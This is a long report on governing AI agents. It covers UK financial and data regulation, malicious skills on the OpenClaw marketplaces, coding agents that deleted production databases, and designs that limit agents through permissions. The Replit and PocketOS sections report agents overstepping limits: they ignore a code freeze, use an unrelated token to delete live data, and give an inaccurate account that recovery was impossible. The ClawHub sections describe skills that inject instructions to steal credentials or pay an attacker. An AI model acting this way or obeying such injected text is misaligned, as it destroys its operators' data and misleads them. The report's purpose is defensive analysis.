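Companies generally need the FCA's authorisation to carry out regulated financial activities in the UK. The FCA says that whether a business needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, even if the business is called a technology provider. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that technology companies may come under financial regulation as their products begin to arrange borrowing, payments or investments.

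Albu lists the activities that may require authorisation. The examples here are illustrations, and whether a real case requires authorisation would depend on the details.

| What a personal agent does | Activity that may need authorisation |
|---|---|
| Explains how overdrafts work | Probably none |
| Recommends a particular pension to its user | Financial advice |
| Presents an offer to invest in a fund | Financial promotion |
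| Finds a lender and submits a loan application | Credit broking |
| Pays a bill from the user's account | Payment services |

An agent can move down this table after launch. If a company adds a payment tool in a routine update, a product that previously needed no authorisation may now need it. The FCA intends to keep assessing services as they change, and it can intervene against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation. A company's change review should therefore check whether a new tool changes the agent's legal status, as well as whether the tool works.

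The FCA asks what an agent actually does, which suits general-purpose agents better than the EU's test of intended purpose. However, Parliament sets the boundary of financial regulation, so the FCA cannot extend it to harmful activities that fall outside.

The regulator also expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of any financial information, and to back them with operational safeguards. The safeguards matter more, because a disclaimer cannot stop an agent from making a bad transfer.

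#### Examples of good and poor practice

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), first published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, adds examples of good practice and areas for improvement. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA says agents need clear limits to protect consumers. For the savings agent, these limits might be a maximum weekly transfer and a minimum balance that it always leaves in the current account.

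The examples come from the FCA's supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where companies can test products with the regulator's help. They may be better evidence than the mostly self-reported case studies in Singapore's framework, because a supervisor sees problems that companies would not choose to publicise. But the examples do not set a minimum standard, and a firm still has to judge how closely its own agent resembles them.

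### Personal agents and the four regulators

The FCA works on agents with three fellow members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the ICO. A single shopping agent could raise concerns for all four at once, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026).

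The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement issued on 30 October, covers how existing law applies to personal agents, which act on behalf of consumers. In November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about its work and its expectations of companies. Some companies had approached the regulators early, but the DRCF complained in the letter that "engagement has not been consistently early or open". In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) welcomed the letter and criticised the government for having no published position on agents that use public services for citizens.

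Meta's UK launch of its personal agent, Muse, on 24 November was an early test for the regulators. The CMA (2026) had discussed consumer law with Meta for several weeks, and Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA also expects suppliers to explain an agent's risks, give people easy control over its access and autonomy, and advertise accurately what it does. A supplier that advertised an agent as always asking before spending would struggle to defend a default setting that let it spend £50 without asking.

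The case shows that existing law can change a product's terms before launch. It is weaker evidence on safety, because fair terms do not make an agent reliable. The outcome also depended on Meta telling the CMA about its plans. The CMA is still reviewing how Muse works in practice.

### A statutory code on data protection

The ICO turned its attention to AI agents on 8 October. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". Heaton (2026) tells small businesses in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that responsibility for personal data lies mostly with the business that uses an agent, not with the company that built it.

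The ICO also opened a call for evidence on six themes, including security, logging and who counts as the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The call closed on 20 November and will contribute to a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). Courts and the ICO must take a statutory code into account where relevant, so it has more force than ordinary guidance, although breaking it is not in itself an offence.

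The call contains 30 requests for evidence. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, picks out three of the technical subjects:

- **Session isolation** keeps information from one user's session out of another's.
- **Tamper-evident logs** reveal whether anyone has altered them.
- **Agent identifiers** in six parts would help show which agent acted.

Rijo asks whether current protocols can supply this evidence. If they cannot, the ICO will have to choose between a code that few firms can follow at first and one that requires less evidence than an investigator needs.

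### Existing rules or new ones

The industry body techUK defends the present system in *Agents of Change* (2026), which credits the UK's principles-based rules with letting financial firms innovate responsibly. Such rules let a bank choose its own controls, and the argument for them resembles the one for Singapore's voluntary framework. The DRCF's foresight paper on agents found that an agent's autonomy does not change an organisation's legal responsibility, according to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*.

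The same forum also gave reasons for change in April, when it said that agents posed challenges that were outpacing existing oversight, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The law firm Wiggin quotes the forum's warning that cascading errors and opaque interactions between agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility". A customer with a clear right to compensation could still be unable to prove which company's agent caused the loss.

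In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee published a report on whether the regulators were doing enough about AI in finance, and the regulators replied in April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA's review of AI in retail finance followed in July, as Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) reports. The trade press disagreed about where policy was heading. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) described a call for tougher rules, but two days later Hodge (2026), in *No new rules as U.K. financial services sector champions AI*, reported that there would be no new rules. The FCA's November approach is closer to Hodge's account, although the regulator also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers.

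The survey gives some support to waiting, because few firms plan to let agents make payments or decide outcomes for customers in the next year. It also shows the limits of general duties, since about half of the firms surveyed did not report ongoing monitoring even though those duties already applied to them.

A specific minimum standard for monitoring and logs would be more useful than another rule making banks accountable for their agents, which would add little. This applies at least to agents that can move money or decide whether someone gets credit. The ICO's code could provide part of the standard where personal data is involved. techUK wants a dedicated workstream on governing agents, perhaps through the AI Consortium that the Bank of England and the FCA run. Banks' dependence on the same few suppliers calls for direct oversight of those suppliers, because new duties on individual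 banks would do little to address it.

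## OpenClaw and the risks of third-party components

Users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, often depend on many small suppliers they cannot identify, whereas the UK's banks depend on a few large suppliers that they can name and sign contracts with.

OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and works as a personal assistant. Its user sends requests through WhatsApp, Slack or another chat service, and the agent can read files, draft emails, run programs and remember earlier conversations. It usually relies on another company's model, such as Claude or GPT, for planning. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, describes OpenClaw as a former hobby project released without extensive security testing. By late April a public database listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities in it. More than ten were critical, meaning an attacker might take over the whole system remotely.

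Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are packages built around a text file of instructions for the agent and sometimes include program code. People share skills on public marketplaces, the largest of which is ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone whose account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, was at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub. A clerk at the furniture maker who wanted OpenClaw to read invoices might well start with a PDF skill from ClawHub.

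### What researchers found on ClawHub

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) reported on 1 February that 341 of them were malicious and 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools and the like. Their instructions included first installing an extra program, which stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, including PDF tools and fake security scanners, among more than 10,700 skills.

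Other companies reported different numbers. Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh, and confirmed 76 as malicious. It found security flaws of some kind, including careless handling of passwords, in 1,467 skills, which its headline describes as malicious payloads. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* counted at least 1,184 malicious skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), these came from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

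The malicious share was therefore about 2% by Snyk's count and 12% by Koi's, within the same week. ClawHub was adding and removing skills daily, and the companies used different criteria. They also sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results. None of these counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything. But even the lowest figure, about one skill in fifty, is far too high for a firm that lets staff install any skill they like.

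Attackers can republish malicious skills after they are removed. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a skill with 7,743 downloads that ClawHub removed on 3 February. The attacker published a renamed version later that day.

ClawHub then began scanning skills automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May and found five harmful skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two closely resembled the ClawHavoc skills, and another was too large for many scanners to process. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening.

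Scanners also disagree with one another. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis by Koc and colleagues of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. Only one of three scanners had flagged more than 80% of the suspect skills, and all three agreed on just 0.69%. The disagreements must include both false alarms and missed threats, and a firm that relies on one scanner cannot tell which of these errors it is making.

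### Default settings

OpenClaw's default settings make a bad skill more dangerous. The agent has all the permissions of the account that installs it, so it can open any file that its user can, including stored passwords and keys. It runs in a sandbox only if the user turns this on. It may accept instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel. It writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so the furniture maker could lose the evidence of an attack by switching off the clerk's computer.

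IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful, but argues that users should grant this access deliberately rather than by overlooking a setting.

### How a skill differs from a software library

Programmers have long built software from libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote. Libraries can also contain malware, but a programmer chooses each one and decides when the program calls it. In an agent, the model makes many of these choices while the system runs, which creates four differences.

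A tool's description can change what an agent does, whereas a software library's documentation has no effect on the program that uses the library. Agents read tool descriptions to decide which tools to use, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that they choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A skill's text can also contain risky instructions for the agent. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March. It estimates that 910 had risky installation instructions in the text the model reads, compared with about 40 in the installer programs that a conventional scan would check.

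A program treats what a library returns as data, but an agent may follow instructions in a tool's output. Even a tool that isn't malicious can therefore pass on a prompt injection written by someone else.

**The component uses the agent's permissions.** A library also normally has the same permissions as the program that uses it, so Snyk overstates the difference when it contrasts skills with traditional packages that run in isolation. But agents tend to have more permissions than other programs. A PDF library in an accounting program might be able to read the accounts, while a PDF skill in OpenClaw might also be able to read the clerk's email and send messages in the clerk's name.

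**The component can change after approval.** A programmer can keep using one version of a library until someone has checked the next, but keeping one version of a skill doesn't help if the skill fetches its instructions from the internet each time it runs. Unit 42 found a skill that posed as a financial adviser. Before every answer, it downloaded a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the installed skill. A remote MCP server raises the same problem, because its operator can change what a tool does without changing its name.

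Skills can also be unsafe because honest authors make mistakes. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills in which the computer could run text from the agent as a command. They also tested 200 skills that their scanner had flagged, by hiding harmless commands in outside content given to a live agent. The agent ran the hidden command with 48.5% of the skills, but almost always in its own command line, before the skill had started. The command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5% of cases. The test used GPT-4o mini, an old model, so the rates may be different today. But the result suggests that the harness needs fixing before most of the skills do. As a structural control, Li and colleagues recommend no longer passing a skill's inputs through the command line.

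### Skills that turned malicious later

The ClawHavoc skills were harmful from the start, but in August 2026 the security company Zenity described a campaign in which skills became harmful only later. It took place on skills.sh, which the software company Vercel runs. Attackers copied real skills, published them under similar names and left them harmless while the number of installations grew. They then added instructions for agents to search for access keys and database logins. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports more than 1.7 million installations for one family of these skills. Zenity stressed that this figure counts downloads, not victims, and one person or automated system may download a skill many times.

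The campaign spread because users and marketplaces treated past good behaviour as proof of safety. A check at publication would have found nothing wrong, and each new installation made a skill look more trustworthy to the next user. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to delete their installed copies.

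Zenity (2026) released a free service that runs a skill in a closed environment and monitors what it does, which can catch behaviour that reading the code would miss. It would still pass a skill whose attacker had not yet added the harmful part.

A similar campaign was still active in late November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR found fake coding skills in 487 public code repositories. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had altered them using a stolen access token. One of the skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

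In September attackers also compromised a genuine product, MemTensor's plugin that gives OpenClaw a longer memory. According to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, attackers broke into the company's release process and published three malicious versions of the plugin under its name. These versions stole keys for cloud services and code repositories. Checking the publisher's identity would not have exposed the attack, because the publisher was listed correctly as MemTensor.

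### Which defences would have worked

Nobody has tested the recommended defences against these attacks under controlled conditions, but the published accounts are detailed enough to judge what each defence would probably have done.

| Defence | ClawHavoc's fake skills | Skills that turned malicious on skills.sh | MemTensor's hijacked plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of verified publishers | Stops most | Stops most | Does not stop it |
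| Allow list with fixed versions | Stops any that the firm has not approved | Keeps the harmless version in use | Keeps the earlier version in use |
| Software bill of materials | Does not stop them | Helps find affected computers | Helps find affected computers |
| Sandbox with limited internet access | Works only if the program runs inside it | Limits what the skill can steal and send | Limits what the plugin can steal and send |
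| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |
| Contract terms | No known party to hold to them | No known party to hold to them | May help afterwards, if the firm has a contract |

#### Trusted registries

ClawHub is itself a registry, so the protection a registry gives must depend on the checks it makes. If ClawHub had verified publishers' identities, the twelve accounts behind ClawHavoc would have been much harder to create and replace. IMDA advises using only skills with code that anyone can inspect, and with either a known publisher or a verifiable record of how the publisher built them. Users also have to recognise the right name. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported a form of squatting on ClawHub, in which publishers claim names that users are likely to associate with someone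 else.

A firm can avoid much of this by keeping its own registry. The furniture maker might need ten components, and someone could check each publisher through its official website before adding the component.

#### Allow lists and fixed versions

The strongest defence in the table is an allow list that names exact versions. If the clerk had installed a harmless skill from skills.sh in the spring, this list would have blocked the malicious update until somebody reviewed it. A list of names without versions would have let the update through.

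Pinning the skill to one version would not have helped with the false financial adviser, because the installed file never changed. A reviewer could have rejected the skill for fetching instructions from an outside website. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills fetched and ran outside content this way, compared with 21% of the skills it had confirmed as malicious. A firm could therefore ban the practice and lose few useful skills.

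A remote MCP server is harder to pin to one version because the deployer has no copy of it. The harness can store the approved tool descriptions and block the server if they change, but it cannot detect changes to the software behind them. The deployer either needs the operator to give notice of those changes or has to run its own copy of the server.

#### Software bills of materials

A bill of materials, which is a list of parts, helps a firm respond to an attack but does not prevent one by itself. When news of the MemTensor plugin broke, a firm with an up-to-date list could have found every computer running one of the three bad versions within minutes.

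The usual kind of list would miss a great deal about skills. Li and colleagues found that more than half of ClawHub's skills contained no code at all, and most skills did not declare the libraries they used. Such lists can also flag many harmless faults. Of the skills whose libraries the researchers could identify, 49.6% (1,555) relied on a version with a known vulnerability, but text from the agent could reach the vulnerable code in only 47 of them. A more useful inventory for an agent would include its skills and MCP servers, with the version and permissions of each.

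#### Sandboxes and credentials

A sandbox leaves little for a malicious skill to steal. IMDA recommends running the agent on a separate device or cloud computer, and warns that software containers alone may not isolate it well enough. It also advises sending all the agent's internet traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to approved destinations. Such a proxy could have stopped stolen keys from leaving and blocked the false adviser's product list.

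But many ClawHavoc skills asked the user, not the agent, to install the extra program. If the clerk did this on an ordinary work computer, the program would have run outside the agent's sandbox. The furniture maker would also need to stop staff from installing unapproved software, which is a long-standing security practice not specific to AI.

IMDA also suggests that an agent hold only a placeholder credential and that the proxy add the real key to each approved request. A thief who copied the placeholder could not use it elsewhere. But neither narrow credentials nor the identity checks in the Five Eyes guidance can stop a malicious skill from misusing access the agent has. Unit 42 found a skill that directed agents to pay cryptocurrency into the skill operator's wallet. A low payment limit would have reduced the loss, and an approved list of recipients would have prevented it.

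#### Contracts

A contract cannot help against an anonymous publisher, and many legitimate skills are free, with publishers who promise nothing. With a commercial vendor, contract terms requiring notice and compensation might speed up the response and pay for some of the damage, but they would not have stopped the theft.

For a small firm, the best combination of measures is probably to use a short list of components at fixed versions and to run the agent on a separate computer with no personal passwords on it. These two measures would have stopped most of the attacks described here or made them much less harmful, and neither requires the firm to judge whether a scanner's results are correct.

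### Restricting vendors' agents at MSD

Large companies also get agents inside the software they already buy. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses several such products. By default, it allows a vendor's agent to act only within that vendor's own platform, according to an IMDA case study. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents on their own products but may not have tested what happens when an agent acts on another company's system.

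At the furniture maker, an agent built into the accounting software could match invoices and draft payments, but could not search the mailbox or change the warehouse records. If an attacker took over the agent, the damage would mostly stay in the accounts. That could still be serious because the company's money is managed there, so the rule does not replace limits on what the agent may do inside its own platform.

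MSD also sorts agents into five levels by how freely they can act. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, and those at the highest need software that enforces company policy while they run. MSD was still building that software when IMDA published the case study.

The restriction removes much of what makes agents attractive. Processing an invoice involves the mailbox, the warehouse and the accounts, and under MSD's default a person or other approved software would have to transfer information between them. MSD has not published how many useful tasks its rule prevents or how often it grants exceptions.

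### How GovTech opened access to MCP servers

GovTech's gradual rollout of coding agents shows how an organisation can start with no outside tools and add them later. In October 2025, GovTech gave its own developers two coding agents for use on less critical systems. The developers could use the agents' built-in features but could not connect the agents to any MCP server.

During this phase GovTech set up central logging and tried out a system that let developers reach approved MCP servers from inside a sandbox. It also had testers attack the system to check its protections. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case study in May 2026. GovTech planned to open the servers one at a time according to demand and risk, starting with the design tool Figma and then others such as the code platform GitLab. Contractors would get the coding agents last.

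The caution inconvenienced developers, who went about seven months without MCP servers, apart from the trial. The first version of the system also required each developer to set up a complicated local environment, and GovTech had to host some of the infrastructure itself. GovTech later switched to the coding tools' built-in sandboxes and an MCP gateway managed by the internet company Cloudflare, where available. This made the system easier to use, but GovTech now relies on Cloudflare to control its access to other outside companies, which is a small example of the concentration that worries the Bank of England.

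GovTech reported no figures for lost productivity or attacks prevented. It built the logs and the approved list before it opened the connections. That order is still worth copying, because a firm that starts with open access has to take tools away from people who already depend on them.

### The cost in usefulness

IMDA recommends keeping OpenClaw away from financial transactions, sensitive data and the user's main computer, and using several narrow agents instead of one with access to everything. These limits would remove many of the reasons people install OpenClaw. The furniture maker, for example, could use it to research timber prices but not to pay invoices. The advice seems right given OpenClaw's record, and the firm can still automate invoices with a product designed for businesses.

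Reviewing components also takes skilled work. Li and colleagues needed about two person-months to label more than 3,400 flagged cases. A firm that uses ten skills has far less to review, but it may not employ anyone who can do it, and it has to repeat part of the work with every update.

Staying on a fixed version can also become dangerous. IMDA tells users to install OpenClaw's security fixes promptly, and OpenClaw's developers had released over 100 updates by late April. Yet an update to the agent can stop an approved skill from working. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a redesign that broke many skills at once because OpenClaw had no stable, versioned interface for them. A firm may therefore have to choose between leaving a known vulnerability in place and risking the loss of skills its staff rely on. It can reduce this conflict by installing few skills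 and reviewing security fixes faster than new features.

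## Production databases deleted by coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software, have destroyed data even when, unlike in the attacks on OpenClaw's users, nobody was trying to do harm. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected 547 confirmed failures of such agents from GitHub issue trackers and found that the most consequential ones arose during ordinary tasks.

Two well-documented cases involve a production database, which holds the live data a business depends on. Developers normally test changes on a separate copy first, in a development or staging environment.

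### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had a prototype within hours and was soon spending hundreds of dollars on extra usage, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

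Lemkin then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but it is uncertain how many of them concerned the freeze, because The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about them after describing a different fault, in which the agent invented 4,000 records.

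On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database anyway. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr said the agent ran destructive commands after some of its queries returned nothing. SaaStr had not realised that the live app and the version under development shared one database.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked, although Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks that included database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's answer deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A wrong guess would explain the answer just as well. In either case, a firm should ask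 the vendor about recovery rather than rely on the agent's answer.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. It also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to CPO Magazine. Lemkin did not publish the full prompts, so outsiders cannot check exactly which instructions the agent received.

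Replit's current documentation describes stricter controls. The agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. Before that happens, Replit flags any changes that could remove data, and the user must approve them. If a user removes a production database by mistake, Replit can restore it for up to seven days afterward.

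These changes do not enforce a code freeze. On 20 July Lemkin complained that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one, and the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would solve the problem. But once the databases are separate, an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only the development database.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what followed:

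1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. The token also allowed every other operation at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
4. The agent sent Railway one request, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
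5. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when the data still seemed lost. Railway recovered it from its own backups, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, which makes Claude.

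Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped much, because these limits restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, and a token for managing the live site's domains has to work in production. To rule out the deletion, Railway would have needed tokens that could only change domains.

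Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its programming interface (API), which the agent used, did not. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups.

### Four conditions for a permanent loss

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, caused by the combination of the model's behaviour, credentials, tools and delegated authority. Four conditions had to hold for either company to lose its data permanently.

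| Condition | Replit | PocketOS | Structural control that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a credential | The platform connected the agent to the database | The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Keep keys out of files the agent can read; issue short-lived keys for each task |
| The credential reaches production | Test and live data shared one database | The token covered the whole account | Separate databases; tokens limited by environment and operation |
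| Deletion needs no second step | The agent's commands took effect at once | One request deleted the volume | Delayed deletion, or confirmation through a channel the agent cannot use |
| The same route reaches the backups | No: the rollback still worked | In part: the customer's backups went, but Railway's offsite copies survived | Backups under a separate account |

Both companies got their data back because the last condition did not fully hold. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a similar case from February 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club together with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found another snapshot that the company had kept internally. In all three cases, the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were lucky, because the surviving copy belonged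 to the hosting company and was not part of their backup plan.

Four independent controls that each failed one time in ten would all fail together only once in 10,000 times. The four at PocketOS were not independent, because a single token gave access to production and allowed a deletion that also removed the customer's backups. A deployer can check for this shared weakness by listing everything each credential could delete and making sure that at least one recent backup is not on the list.

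### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

The probability of a permanent loss can be written as a product:

P(loss) = P(agent attempts the deletion) × P(system carries it out) × P(nobody can restore the data)

Instructing an agent not to delete a database makes it less likely to try, but by an unknown amount. Permissions that exclude deletion prevent an attempt from succeeding, and a separate backup reduces the loss if data is deleted. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a prompt makes some of an agent's possible paths less likely but cannot block an action the agent proposes. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such prompt-based rules "Pretty Please" requests.

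The instructions in place at PocketOS show how a prompt can fail without any attack. When asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requested them. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the rule covered the deletion only if the model applied the rule's purpose beyond its wording.

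The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, but if this one is right, even a perfectly worded rule about production would have failed, because the agent had not identified the target as production. Permissions apply whether or not the model identifies the target correctly.

Better models make such mistakes rarer but have not ended them. Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for the best model Cursor offered. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one, and that backups saved only some of the data.

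Permissions can fail too. Nobody at PocketOS knew how much the company's token allowed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed permission systems for agents and found none that proved its enforcement was correct. An untested permission may give a firm false confidence. A simple test is to create an empty volume and try to delete it with a token that should not allow deletion.

### Harms that a rule cannot define

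Fixed limits work best when the forbidden action is easy to describe. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers whose agents ran commands without approval for each one, on computers that held production credentials. Two of the agents deleted tables from production databases, but the deletions did no harm because the developers had just created these temporary tables and meant to rebuild them. The paper presents this as an anonymised example, not as evidence of how often this happens.

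A rule against deleting production tables would have blocked this legitimate work, but allowing such deletions would have left customers' records exposed. The team could avoid both problems by giving agents a separate area for temporary tables and letting them delete only there. With redesigns like this, teams can often use permissions where they would otherwise have to rely on judgement.

Some limits depend on what has already happened in a task. The furniture maker might let its invoice agent read suppliers' bank details and send emails, but not send an email outside the firm after reading those details. Ordinary permissions cannot set this limit, because each action is acceptable on its own. Software can enforce it by checking each proposed action against the earlier steps, still without relying on a model's judgement.

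Other harms can't be defined exactly. No list of forbidden words would catch every insulting reply to a supplier or misleading description of a chair. As IMDA accepts, a model may be the most effective safeguard against such harms. But the checking model can also make mistakes or be manipulated by a prompt injection. The firm should therefore let it block actions or refer them to a person, but never let it grant access that the agent's permissions exclude. If the checking model misses something, the agent can still do only what its permissions allow.

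### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, built an agent to run the monthly payroll, which includes working out salaries and government contributions, checking expense claims and paying staff. Unlike in the two coding setups, the agent's authority, spending and access to data are all fixed outside the model, according to the company's own account, published by IMDA.

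Before each payroll run, the human resources director issues a signed digital credential. It sets which employees' records the agent may access, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to the sum of base salaries plus a margin.

Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that other software cannot read. The agent receives only employee reference codes and general reasons for any problem. Each action passes through the protected hardware, which checks it against the credential, blocks anything outside the limits and records the attempt in a tamper-proof log.

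Suppose the furniture maker used this design for a payroll with €120,000 in base salaries and a 5% margin, giving a ceiling of €126,000. If hidden text in an expense receipt led the agent to request a transfer of €160,000, the hardware would reject it. A false claim for €3,000 would fit under the ceiling, so only the limits on individual claims could stop it. But the agent could not redirect a salary by substituting another account number, because it never handles account numbers.

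The ceiling matters because a payment has no equivalent of Railway's 48-hour delay, so the limits have to work beforehand.

Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, and the case study gives no error rates, number of blocked payments or results from outside testing. It describes the risk of leaks through the agent as "eliminated by design". That is plausible for data the agent never receives, but it does not cover faults in the protected software. The design also moves much of the risk to the director, because the hardware will enforce whatever margin the director sets, even 50%.

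### Whether tight limits remove the benefit

Payroll suits this design because the firm knows roughly what it will pay and to whom. A developer often cannot list beforehand what a coding agent will need, and an agent that has to stop at every obstacle saves little time. The three developers had turned approvals off because the requests interrupted their work, and this made their agents faster.

However, limits can sometimes make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added short, fixed checks that compared each action an agent proposed with the current state of a database before the action ran. The agent completed more tasks on the paper's benchmark because the checks blocked mistakes that would have corrupted the data beyond recovery. The result comes from one kind of test, in which the agent's tools allowed actions that the policy prohibited, and it may not apply to open-ended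 work.

A sandbox preserves more of the agent's freedom. Replit's agent can still create and delete tables in the development database. Problems arise when the work moves to production, because test data rarely contains all the oddities of real data. Replit lets users try a change on a temporary copy of production first, but careless approval can still cause damage. If a user renames a column and does not confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the column's data.

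Making actions reversible barely slows the agent. With Railway's delay, an agent can request a deletion and carry on working, and the main drawback for the customer is extra storage. But the delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours. The car rental firms would have noticed at once, but a firm might not miss an old archive for months. The delay also applies only to whole volumes, so an agent with the database's own password could still delete or overwrite records inside one. The firm needs regular backups to recover those records, and should practise restoring them.

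Firms can also expand an agent's permissions in stages, as MSD does by requiring stronger controls at each level of autonomy. SaaStr recommends that agents earn wider access by proving reliable, but a good record on harmless tasks is weak evidence that an agent will avoid a rare and catastrophic mistake. The furniture maker could limit a coding agent to a copy of its invoice records until the company has restored those records from a backup that the agent cannot reach, and then let the agent change the live records.

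## Human approval of coding agents' actions

A firm may still want a person to approve some of the actions that an agent's permissions allow, such as changing live records. The best evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, whose makers can record approval requests and users' responses. Much of the data therefore comes from companies that sell agents and would like them to work with fewer interruptions.

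### How oversight changes with experience

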